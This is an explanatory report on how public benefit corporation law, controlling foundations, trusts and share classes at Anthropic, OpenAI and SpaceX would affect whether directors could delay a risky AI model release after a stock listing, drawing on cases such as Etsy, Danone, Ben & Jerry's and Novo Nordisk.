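Because a founder can change her mind, sell her shares or die, some companies write a public purpose into their charter or hand control to a foundation. These arrangements have often survived a stock market listing, but charters have not protected managers from shareholders who wanted higher profits. The foundations that have kept control for decades mostly have purposes that depend on the company making money. None of the best-known cases involves a listed company that gave up large profits for years to protect outsiders, as a cautious AI developer might have to.

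### What Delaware law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic's chosen benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

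The law doesn't specify how much weight directors should give each interest. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) note that directors could give profit a third of the weight, or only 20%, and that Delaware's courts have offered no guidance.

The six-week delay described earlier costs shareholders a net $1 billion and saves outsiders an expected $5 billion. Directors of an ordinary company could lose in court if they approved it for the outsiders' sake, but directors of a PBC could approve it without that legal risk. PBC directors could also refuse the delay by giving each dollar of harm to outsiders less than a fifth of the weight of a dollar lost by shareholders, and they would probably be just as safe legally.

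Directors satisfy the duty to balance if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict. Directors who fail this test usually owe no damages if they had no conflict and the charter contains a common clause that shields them from such claims.

The duty to be informed is the part most likely to change what a board does. Directors would have a weak defence if they released a model without reading their safety team's warning, but a strong one if they read the warning, discussed it and released the model anyway.

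A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the goals and how to measure progress toward them. Unless its charter or bylaws require it, the company doesn't have to publish the report or have a third party check it. A developer could therefore report how many safety papers it published and omit the launches it refused to delay.

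### Who can sue

People harmed by a PBC can't sue its directors for failing to balance their interests, because the directors owe them no such duty. Only shareholders can bring that claim, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. At a value of $1.75 trillion, roughly what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading, 2% would be $35 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares.

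A listing therefore lets far more investors sue to enforce the duty. While OpenAI is private, a shareholder or group needs 2% of the company to sue, a stake worth about $17 billion at its March valuation. After a listing, thousands of funds and wealthy individuals could qualify. A charity worried about AI could also buy enough shares, though shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must generally have owned stock when the board made the decision they are challenging.

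The lower threshold also helps shareholders who think the company spends too much on safety, and they have more money to gain from a lawsuit. Courts would apply the same test to them as to shareholders who want more safety spending, and that test is lenient toward directors. The law thus permits directors to spend on safety but seldom compels them to. A company can adopt a stricter rule in its charter. Fried and Reiter read OpenAI's charter as requiring directors to ignore profit on matters of safety and security.

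### Takeovers and leaving the status

PBC directors have more freedom to turn down a buyer. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Had Twitter been a PBC, its board could have weighed the effect on users and the public. This freedom only partly answers Hart and Zingales's worry that small shareholders will sell a responsibly run company to somebody who plans to run it badly, because a PBC's board may still accept such an offer.

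A company can also stop being a PBC, and a 2020 reform that encouraged companies to adopt the status made it easier to drop. Until July 2020, dropping it took the votes of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. A simple majority is now enough to adopt or drop it (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). According to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), the same reform ended objecting shareholders' statutory right to have a court value their shares and make the company pay them that amount.

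The board normally has to propose dropping public-benefit status before shareholders vote on it, and a company can set a higher voting threshold in its charter. At Anthropic, the other shareholders could not win a general vote to drop the status without the founders' support.

### Listed benefit corporations

Few public benefit corporations (PBCs) are listed, and Ortutay noted that all of them are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, with nearly all votes cast in favor. The insurer Lemonade and the eyewear company Warby Parker were already PBCs when they listed, in 2020 and 2021.

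Lemonade's shares later fell by more than 90% from their peak, but the company remained a PBC and kept giving leftover premiums to charities that its customers chose. In 2021, it donated about $2.3 million and lost about $241 million, so ending the donations would hardly have helped its shareholders. Warby Parker's shares also fell steeply, and it kept donating glasses when customers bought a pair, but those donations also help it sell glasses. Veeva's stated purpose includes making its customers' industries more productive, a goal that most business software companies share.

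These companies show that a public benefit corporation can list, disappoint its investors and keep its status, but they are weak evidence of what would happen at a developer that might have to give up a month's sales of its best product.

### Etsy and Danone

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, listed in 2015. The non-profit B Lab had certified its social and environmental standards, but it was legally an ordinary company with one vote per share. In May 2017, an activist fund with about 2% of the shares publicly criticised its spending. Etsy's board replaced the chief executive, and within two months the company had announced it would cut more than a fifth of its jobs. B Lab required Etsy to become a public-benefit corporation to stay certified. Etsy declined and gave up its certificate at the end of the year.

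Etsy's costs had been growing quickly, and its share price rose by well over half between the activist's letter and the end of the year. Investors may therefore have been right that the company was wasting money. Some of its social aims also survived. In 2019, Etsy began offsetting the carbon emissions from its deliveries, at a cost of less than a cent per package.

The French food company Danone made a stronger legal commitment. In June 2020, its shareholders voted to make it an *entreprise à mission*, with more than 99% of votes cast in favour. A company with this status must write social and environmental goals into its articles, have a committee monitor them and have an independent body check its progress. Less than nine months later, Danone's board removed the chairman and chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, who had championed the change.

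Danone's shares had lost more than a quarter of their value in 2020, and two investment firms with small stakes had campaigned for new leadership. They complained mainly about poor results compared with rivals, so the mission alone does not explain Faber's removal. Danone kept the legal status under his successor, but the shareholders' near-unanimous vote for it did not protect Faber when results were poor. An AI developer's shareholders could similarly approve of its mission and still want to replace a chief executive who had delayed two models in a row.

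### Ben & Jerry's under a listed parent

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's listed in 1984, and its founders kept control through dual-class shares. By 1999, its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak. Vermont law expressly allowed directors to consider the community and the benefits of staying independent, but in 2000 the company agreed to a takeover by Unilever, a listed consumer goods group.

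Fried and Reiter describe the unusual protection Unilever accepted in return. Ben & Jerry's got an 11-member board with nine independent directors, who chose their own successors. These nine were responsible for the social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades, both sides kept their disputes private. According to the board, its objections stopped a Vermont factory from closing in 2008.

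The arrangement broke down in July 2021. The board objected to ice cream sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. A year later, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to the business in Israel and the occupied territories, which allowed the sales the board had opposed to continue.

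In 2025, Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, Magnum. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors have challenged the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter argue that the directors harmed both the investors and their own mission, and that OpenAI's non-profit board did the same in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the board's attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced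 it.

Two failures are not enough to reject the whole idea, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The cost to investors is also uncertain. Gioino reported that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. But Unilever also published disappointing results the week of the announcement, and its bid for another company's consumer health business failed the following January.

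Both boards may have had too little power rather than too much. Ben & Jerry's directors could object to a business decision, but Unilever controlled the assets and could bypass the board. OpenAI's directors had full legal control of the company, but they couldn't make its engineers stay. Since engineers can take their skills to a rival, a governing body that wants to delay a model needs their support as well as the legal right to delay it.

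Fried and Reiter add that one company's restraint achieves little if a competitor takes the opportunity it gave up. Unilever, for example, let someone else sell the ice cream. Similarly, if one AI developer refuses to build a product, another may release it, although a delay still prevents accidents with the first developer's own model.

### Foundations that control listed companies

Denmark has much more experience with foundations that control businesses. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* puts their share at 10% of the country's private business and 50% of its research. An industrial foundation has no owners. Its founder usually gives it shares permanently, and its charter specifies what it must do with them.

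The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through a holding company (BioSpace, *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership*). The holding company has only about 28% of the shares but most of the votes, because its special shares each carry ten times the votes of a share the public can buy. The foundation's charter forbids selling the special shares. Fried and Reiter list the foundation's aims as providing a stable basis for the companies' business and research, and supporting medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and scientific and humanitarian causes.

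A foundation also controls the brewer Carlsberg. The Carlsberg Foundation, created in 1876, holds roughly 30% of the shares and about three-quarters of the votes, and uses its dividends to fund science. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters chooses the foundation's directors, so they don't appoint their own successors. The foundation once had to own more than half of Carlsberg's share capital. It changed that rule in 2007, which let the company issue more shares to pay for acquisitions without the foundation losing control.

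### What the research finds

Foundation-owned companies behave a little more patiently than others. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 such companies in Denmark with other Danish companies from 2003 to 2012. Of the foundation-owned companies, 1.5% closed or merged, compared with 2.8% of the others. They also had less debt, with equity financing 52% of their assets, compared with 42% elsewhere. They replaced managers less often too, once the study adjusted for their larger number of managers.

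Foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 and the others 0.46 on a 0-to-1 scale of long-term behaviour that included research spending. Thomsen and colleagues still found a difference when they compared only large companies, so size alone doesn't explain it. But there was no convincing evidence that foundation-owned companies had fewer closures than family-owned ones, which also tend to have patient owners.

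*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), a separate study of listed companies, found no sign that investors lose money under foundation control. It used data from 2001 to 2020 to match foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies had higher profits relative to their assets and higher market values. Investors also reacted better to their acquisition announcements, although managers protected from takeover might be expected to waste money on bad acquisitions.

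The advantage was larger in fields such as life sciences, where outsiders struggle to judge a company's work. That is encouraging for AI, where outsiders struggle too. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that foundation-owned companies maintained their environmental and social activities during the 2008 financial crisis, when many other companies cut theirs.

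However, founders don't choose at random which companies to give to a foundation. A founder with a failing company has little to give away, and one who does create a foundation may already have built an unusually patient business that would have done well under other owners too. Schröder and Thomsen acknowledge this problem. Foundation ownership rarely changes, so they could seldom compare the same company before and after a change. Survival is also partly built into the design, since a foundation whose charter requires it to keep a company will seldom agree to sell it.

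Industrial foundations have also paid for much of this research. In a 2019 *Corrigendum*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed that nine of them, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped fund the project behind the Danish study. Schröder and Thomsen thanked the Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations for support. This is a reason to want independent confirmation, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of evidence from Europe and the United States, also warned that the model depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

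Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies outside the stock market invested more and earned higher profits than listed ones. They suggest that pressure from outside shareholders may weaken a foundation's commitment to the long term, even when the foundation controls the votes. But companies that list may also differ in other ways, such as being older or having fewer good projects left.

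AI developers also finance themselves differently from foundation-owned companies, which, Thomsen and colleagues note, prefer to pay for projects from their own earnings because selling new shares could weaken the foundation's control. Anthropic, with its huge computing contracts, could not have reached its present size on its own earnings. A foundation could keep control by giving itself extra votes, as Novo's does, but the company would still have to pay its computing bills when they came due.

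### Novo Nordisk's new board

In 2025, Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs. In August it appointed a new chief executive to help revive sales of its drug Wegovy, according to Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup*. The board wanted to add a few members with new skills and keep the rest, but the company's controlling foundation wanted a much wider change. Because the foundation held most of the votes, the board called a special shareholders' meeting, as Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reported.

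The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its candidates on 21 October. At the meeting on 14 November, the chair, the vice chair and five other directors stepped down, and shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had been the company's chief executive until 2016, to lead the company's board (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Other shareholders had little say. According to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* (2025), the foundation had 77% of the votes, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained, and a Californian teachers' pension fund voted against the candidates.

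The foundation was evidently defending the company's commercial performance. No one had accused the old board of neglecting patients or research. But commercial success is part of the foundation's mission, because it must support the business under its charter and its grants depend on the company's profits. BioSpace reported that Sørensen planned to stay for two to three years and told investors that the foundation did not want to govern this way in future.

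A controlling foundation can replace most of a listed company's board in less than four weeks. If its charter required it to prevent harm from AI, it could use this power to remove directors who released models recklessly. A foundation like Novo's would be more likely to remove directors whose caution had made the company lose its lead.

### Why some structures lasted

| Company | Who had most of the votes | What the mission asked of shareholders | What happened |
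|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonade | No single holder | Small donations | Mission and legal status kept |
| Etsy | No single holder | Higher spending, some of it probably wasteful | Chief executive replaced, certificate dropped |
| Danone | No single holder | Unclear | Chief executive removed, legal status kept |
| Ben & Jerry's | Unilever, but it could not dismiss the independent directors | Large losses in one dispute | Owner worked around the board |
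| Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg | A foundation | Little, because the mission needs profits | Foundations kept control for decades |

Companies kept their missions when doing so cost shareholders little, regardless of who held the votes. When a mission seemed expensive, a charter or certificate did not stop shareholders from pushing for new managers. A foundation with most of the votes can block such a push, but the Danish foundations have rarely had to choose between their purpose and the company's profits.

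A foundation like Novo's should accept the version of the six-week delay that costs $0.3 billion, because it makes the company more valuable in the long run and the foundation never plans to sell. If the foundation held 28% of the shares, the more expensive version would cost it $280 million and leave it less to spend on the causes in its charter. It would have a reason to accept that delay only if those causes included protecting outsiders from AI.

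Even a foundation with the right purpose and enough votes may need someone else to hold it to that purpose. The Hershey Trust controls the American chocolate company Hershey to fund a school for children in need. In 2002, its trustees tried to sell the company so that the school would not depend on a single business. Many people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs, and Pennsylvania's attorney general won a court order that held up the sale, which the trustees then abandoned. Because the trustees' duty was to the school, the trust's control alone had not protected the company's independence.

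## Who could delay a model at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX?

Suppose each company has finished a model and management wants to release it on schedule. Some directors want six more weeks of safety tests. The delay would cost each company $1.5 billion in profit and make it miss a revenue target it has announced to investors.

At all three companies, management would release a model unless somebody stopped it. OpenAI has the strongest safeguard on paper, because a committee of its controlling foundation can halt a release. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company directly elects three of the seven directors, one short of a majority. Nobody inside SpaceX can overrule Elon Musk for long.

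| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety framework | The chief executive or a person he designates | Management under Musk |
| Who could insist on a delay | A majority of the board and, in one situation, the trust | The foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | The board, until Musk replaced it |
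| Who chooses the directors | The trust elects three and nominates a fourth; the founders' votes decide the other three | The foundation chooses all of them | Musk's votes decide |

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic went further than an ordinary dual-class company and created three classes that carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
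|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | One share, held by a company that belongs to seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the directors |
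| E | Employees other than the seven founders | No | Only on "certain limited matters" |

The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F share's votes, so any four of them can control it, as Wise (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the support of three others. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg. The share lapses if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven in it for 90 days.

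Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Public shareholders have to trust that judgment, because they can't outvote the founders in any general vote.

The company's suppliers can't vote for a faster release either, because their Class N shares have no votes. These shares generally turn into Class A shares when a supplier sells them to an unrelated buyer, which gives the buyer votes. But all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the vote while Class F exists.

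### The trust and the seventh director

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) because the directors of a public benefit corporation don't answer to the public. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to answer to someone other than shareholders when they make the company's most consequential decisions.

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. When it announced a new trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. According to Zinner, they choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and can renew their one-year terms indefinitely.

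Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the choice of five people as trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the founders helped select the first trustees. Their involvement could help preserve the company's mission, or it could mean that the trustees are less independent than they look.

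The trustees may also lack the expertise to judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous. The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on national security. None made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

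The trust elects three of the seven directors on its own. It also nominates the seventh, whom Ortutay described as a potential tie-breaker, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Anthropic expects the founders to control. Most accounts count this seat as the trust's, which would give it a majority of four.

The founders' majority of the general vote helps make that possible. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to select or recommend board candidates. Anthropic is exempt because it is a controlled company, meaning one holder has most of the votes. The Class F share therefore decides three board seats directly and makes it easier for the founders to influence a fourth.

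### How the delay would be decided at Anthropic

Before each release, an Anthropic team checks whether the model could help cyberattackers. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, then decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether the release can go ahead. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), which describes this process, the board and the trust must also approve the risk report if Amodei and the officer rely heavily on the argument that the model adds little to the risks other developers already create.

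That situation could become common, because in a close race a rival will often have released something similar, and a manager who wants to launch will be tempted to point this out. The trustees could then delay the model by withholding their approval. But this power comes from Anthropic's own safety framework, which the company rewrote in February 2026 and could rewrite again.

In other situations, directors who want a delay would have to win a board vote. Frazier had not seen an explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. The board of a Delaware company can still instruct its chief executive, and dismiss him if he refuses.

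If the three directors elected by the trust voted for the delay and the three elected by the founders' votes opposed it, the seventh director would decide. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. Under the charter then in force, Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the listed company kept that rule and the seventh seat were empty, he could release the model.

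The trustees can't order their directors to vote for the delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, according to the company's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and replace directors, but Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority". Finding new directors also takes time, and the model might be on sale before they arrive.

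The founders might not favour the release, and any four of them could use the Class F vote to elect directors who want more testing. Anthropic's management itself chose to delay the company's next training run in November, so that decision didn't show what would happen if the trust's directors wanted a delay that Amodei opposed.

### Changing or overruling the trust

The trust's power also depends on how easily others can change its rules. When Anthropic first described those rules in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change them without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) called this "a kind of failsafe" to protect shareholders. The required majority was to grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

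Later reports put it at 85% of the shareholder vote. That figure predates the listing, the founders' Class F share and the employees' Class E shares, so it is a poor guide to the trust's current position.

For years, outsiders couldn't check the trust's rules because its agreement was secret. In October 2026, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such rule had to be in the agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported on 22 October that the trust could fill the board and block important decisions under undisclosed terms. The listing made the agreement public four days later, when Anthropic published it with its prospectus.

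The employees' shares may now be the most important part of Anthropic's voting structure. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic planned to give staff tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI described Class E shares as carrying a vote on "specified protections". Mowshowitz read the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. These descriptions are consistent with employees deciding some disputes between the founders and the trust.

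If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees are a bigger threat to the trust than public shareholders are. How much bigger depends on which disputes the employees can settle and how large a majority they need. Employees may care more about safety than fund managers do, but most also have far more of their wealth in the company's shares.

Once enough founders leave, Class F lapses and public shareholders gain control of the general vote. The trust keeps its own share, which has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expected the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The founders would also lose their hold over the nominating committee, so the seventh director might become more independent of management.

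Shareholders who think someone is breaking the trust's rules will find it hard to go to court. Sharma reported that an investor or group can enforce the trust agreement only if it has held at least 10% of the eligible voting shares for a year and keeps them until the case ends. Judging from the published stakes, that would take more than a billion shares, about as many as Anthropic sold in its public offering. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold. The trustees would probably have to defend the trust themselves.

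### Could Anthropic afford to wait?

Sharma suggested that boards ask their finance chief what a 90-day delay would do to the company. For Anthropic, roughly $17 billion of contractual commitments would fall due during such a delay, based on the average for the year after September 2026. If the delay cost a tenth of sales at the third-quarter rate, the company would lose about $1.7 billion of revenue. Zinner reported that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale, on top of the $131 billion it already held. Anthropic can therefore afford a 90-day delay, though its managers may not want one.

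Some of Anthropic's financing depends on how fast it grows. Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). But Google has since bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, and according to Zinner, only $10 billion of Google's promised financing was still to come. Losing that $10 billion would hurt Anthropic, but it would not threaten a company with more than $200 billion.

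The founders have a financial reason to avoid a delay, but it would weaken as they gave away shares. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Together they own about a tenth of the company, so they would bear about $100 million of the six-week delay's $1 billion net cost now, and about $20 million after keeping their pledges. Giving away the shares would not reduce their control, because the Class F share doesn't depend on how many other shares they own.

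The founders still have reason to care about the share price despite their pledges. A founder who plans to give $16 billion to charity may want the shares to rise for the charity's sake. Founders also sometimes keep the votes that go with donated shares. Rijo found that Amodei votes the Anthropic shares of two charities.

Anthropic has also put shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which can give money to non-profits or support the company's mission in other ways. Lichtenberg counted 846.8 million shares in the fund, about 5% of the company, while Vonk put the stake at 6.5%. The fund holds Class N shares, which give it no general vote to support a delay.

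### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, owned 26% of it after the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, because they supervise charities. They agreed not to oppose it in return for several promises.

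Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release. Stokel-Walker reported that the committee can do this even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

In the test case, a group of OpenAI staff would assess the model and recommend safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designated would then decide to release it. The directors who wanted a delay could take their concerns to the foundation's committee without winning a vote of the company's board. If the company's directors ignored an order to halt the release, the foundation could replace them all.

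The foundation also has a purpose that could justify the cost. Unlike Denmark's industrial foundations, it exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. With 26% of the shares, it would bear about $260 million of the delay's net cost. The delay would spare outsiders an expected $5 billion of harm, and preventing such harm is part of the foundation's mission.

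But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they could have to judge a launch they had already approved. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the agreement protected the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit to hand out grants with little say over the business.

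OpenAI has slightly separated the foundation's board from the company's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, though he also attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Delaware's attorney general had announced in 2025 that the foundation would have at least two directors outside the company's board within a year. Kolter and Christiano can judge technical evidence about a model better than most company directors could, but they would still need enough of their colleagues to agree with them.

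Altman has an advantage because the release goes ahead if nobody acts. To delay it, the committee has to learn about a problem in time, agree on it and be willing to cost the company billions of dollars. Outsiders can't easily tell how often the committee has tried. As Aprill pointed out, OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how it governs itself.

### Would OpenAI's terms survive a listing?

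Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the foundation's control. It chooses directors through a special right that doesn't depend on owning most of the shares. If new share sales cut its stake from 26% to 15%, it could still replace the whole board.

The agreements with the attorneys general don't depend on who owns the shares either. California and Delaware would still supervise the foundation as a charity and could sue it if it gave up its powers improperly. But an attorney general is an elected politician with many other responsibilities. A lawsuit might restore the foundation's rights after a year or two but would probably come too late to stop a hurried release.

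A listing would give OpenAI's investors a way to help enforce the terms. The company would have to describe the committee's powers in its prospectus. If managers then bypassed the committee, shareholders might be able to sue for having been misled. The prospectus would also address part of Aprill's complaint about secrecy, as Anthropic's prospectus did for its trust.

The more likely danger is that the foundation would keep its powers but stop using them. Most of its wealth is OpenAI stock, worth about $220 billion at the company's March valuation. Once the shares traded, the foundation's board would see within hours how much a delay had reduced the money available for grants. Selling some of the stake would make the foundation less dependent on the share price, and public trading would make that much easier.

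Investors might also ask OpenAI to weaken the committee before the listing, when the company most wants to please them. The foundation could refuse. Anthropic raised a record sum while giving the public no real control over its board, so investors seem willing to accept unusual terms from a company they are eager to invest in.

### SpaceX and Musk's majority

SpaceX has no body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Musk has more than 80% of the votes and is also the chief executive. If its directors voted to delay a Grok model against his wishes, he could use those votes to replace them.

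SpaceX has no public-benefit charter either. Musk founded xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a form much like Delaware's public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, when it was still private and had not yet merged with SpaceX.

Musk would personally bear much more of the cost of a delay than Anthropic's founders would. He holds about 42% of SpaceX's economic rights, so his share of the six-week delay's $1 billion net cost would be roughly $420 million. This gives him a stronger financial reason to refuse the delay, but also a stronger reason to avoid accidents that would damage the company, including kinds that other managers might neglect in order to meet a quarterly target.

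Musk could also order a delay that every other shareholder opposed. In March 2023, he signed an open letter calling for developers to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months, and he registered xAI as a company the same month. Safety at xAI depends largely on whether he chooses to slow development or to compete.

Shareholders who disagreed with Musk would have little recourse in court. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla in a case brought by a shareholder with nine shares. Delaware's supreme court later restored the package. In 2025, Texas passed a law that lets listed companies based there require shareholders to own a minimum stake, which can be set as high as 3%, before they can sue on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake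 is worth $30 billion.

The same law makes such lawsuits harder to win. Shareholders of a listed Texas company generally have to show that its directors committed fraud, knowingly broke the law or did something similarly serious. A director who approved a reckless release after an honest discussion would be protected. Investors can still bring federal claims if SpaceX misleads them about a model's safety, though perhaps only in arbitration.

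Outside SpaceX's formal governance, the American government could order the company to hold back a model, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. SpaceX's engineers could also refuse to work on the release. OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but he was reinstated after most of the staff threatened to quit.

### When legal power was not enough

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had more freedom to ignore investors than most large companies' boards because it belonged to the non-profit that controlled the business. Investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote on the decision and no seat on the board.

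Altman returned within four days of his dismissal, after most of the staff signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, also signed it. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because the company had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

The reasons for Altman's dismissal remain in dispute, although people often describe the episode as a defeat for safety. Stokel-Walker reported that an independent review later found the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about AI safety. Dismissing him was also a far more drastic step than a six-week delay. The directors removed a popular leader with no lasting replacement ready and gave their staff almost no explanation. A committee that published its reasons for holding back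 one model might keep the staff's support.

Anthropic and SpaceX depend on their engineers as much as OpenAI does. After a listing, employees who still held shares would immediately see how a delay affected the share price. During the crisis over Sam Altman's firing in 2023, OpenAI's staff could only guess how it would affect their planned share sale.

Anthropic's employees might not have to threaten to leave. If Mowshowitz is right about their Class E votes, they and the founders could overrule the trust through a legal procedure that OpenAI's staff didn't have. They could also protect the trust by refusing to side with the founders. But the founders might ask for their support just after a delay had lowered the value of the employees' shares.

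## Which listing terms could preserve safety commitments?

OpenAI can still write new safety terms into its charter before it sells shares to the public, and Anthropic and SpaceX could add some later if their founders agreed. Several terms would make managers more willing to accept a delay that pays off for shareholders in the long run. Protecting outsiders is harder, because someone who cares about them must hold a power that managers and shareholders can't take back. A charter also can't stop a less careful rival from winning the company's customers.

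| Term | Effect on short-termism | Effect on the externality |
|---|---|---|
| No profit forecasts | Small | None |
| Pay that vests late | Reduces it | None |
| Pay that the company can take back after incidents | Reduces it | Reduces it if harm to outsiders counts |
| Long-term listing standards | Small | Very small |
| Safety budget fixed in advance | Reduces it | Reduces it up to the amount set aside |
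| Audited reports on safety spending | Reduces it | Only if readers can act on them |
| Class vote on the safety framework | Reduces it | Depends on who holds the class |
| Committee that can halt a release | Reduces it | Depends on who chooses the members |
| Independent evaluator | Reduces it | Only if somebody can act on the findings |
| Outside right to sue | Small | Reduces it |

### Making managers more patient

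A developer could state in its prospectus that it will give no quarterly profit forecasts and will announce no release date until it has finished its safety tests. Managers would then have no forecasts of their own to miss, but investors would lose some information and analysts would still make forecasts. Google's founders told investors in 2004 that they did not plan to give earnings guidance in the usual sense. Houston, Lev and Tucker's *To Guide or Not to Guide?* (2010) found no rise in long-term investment at American companies that stopped giving quarterly guidance, so this term probably does little by itself.

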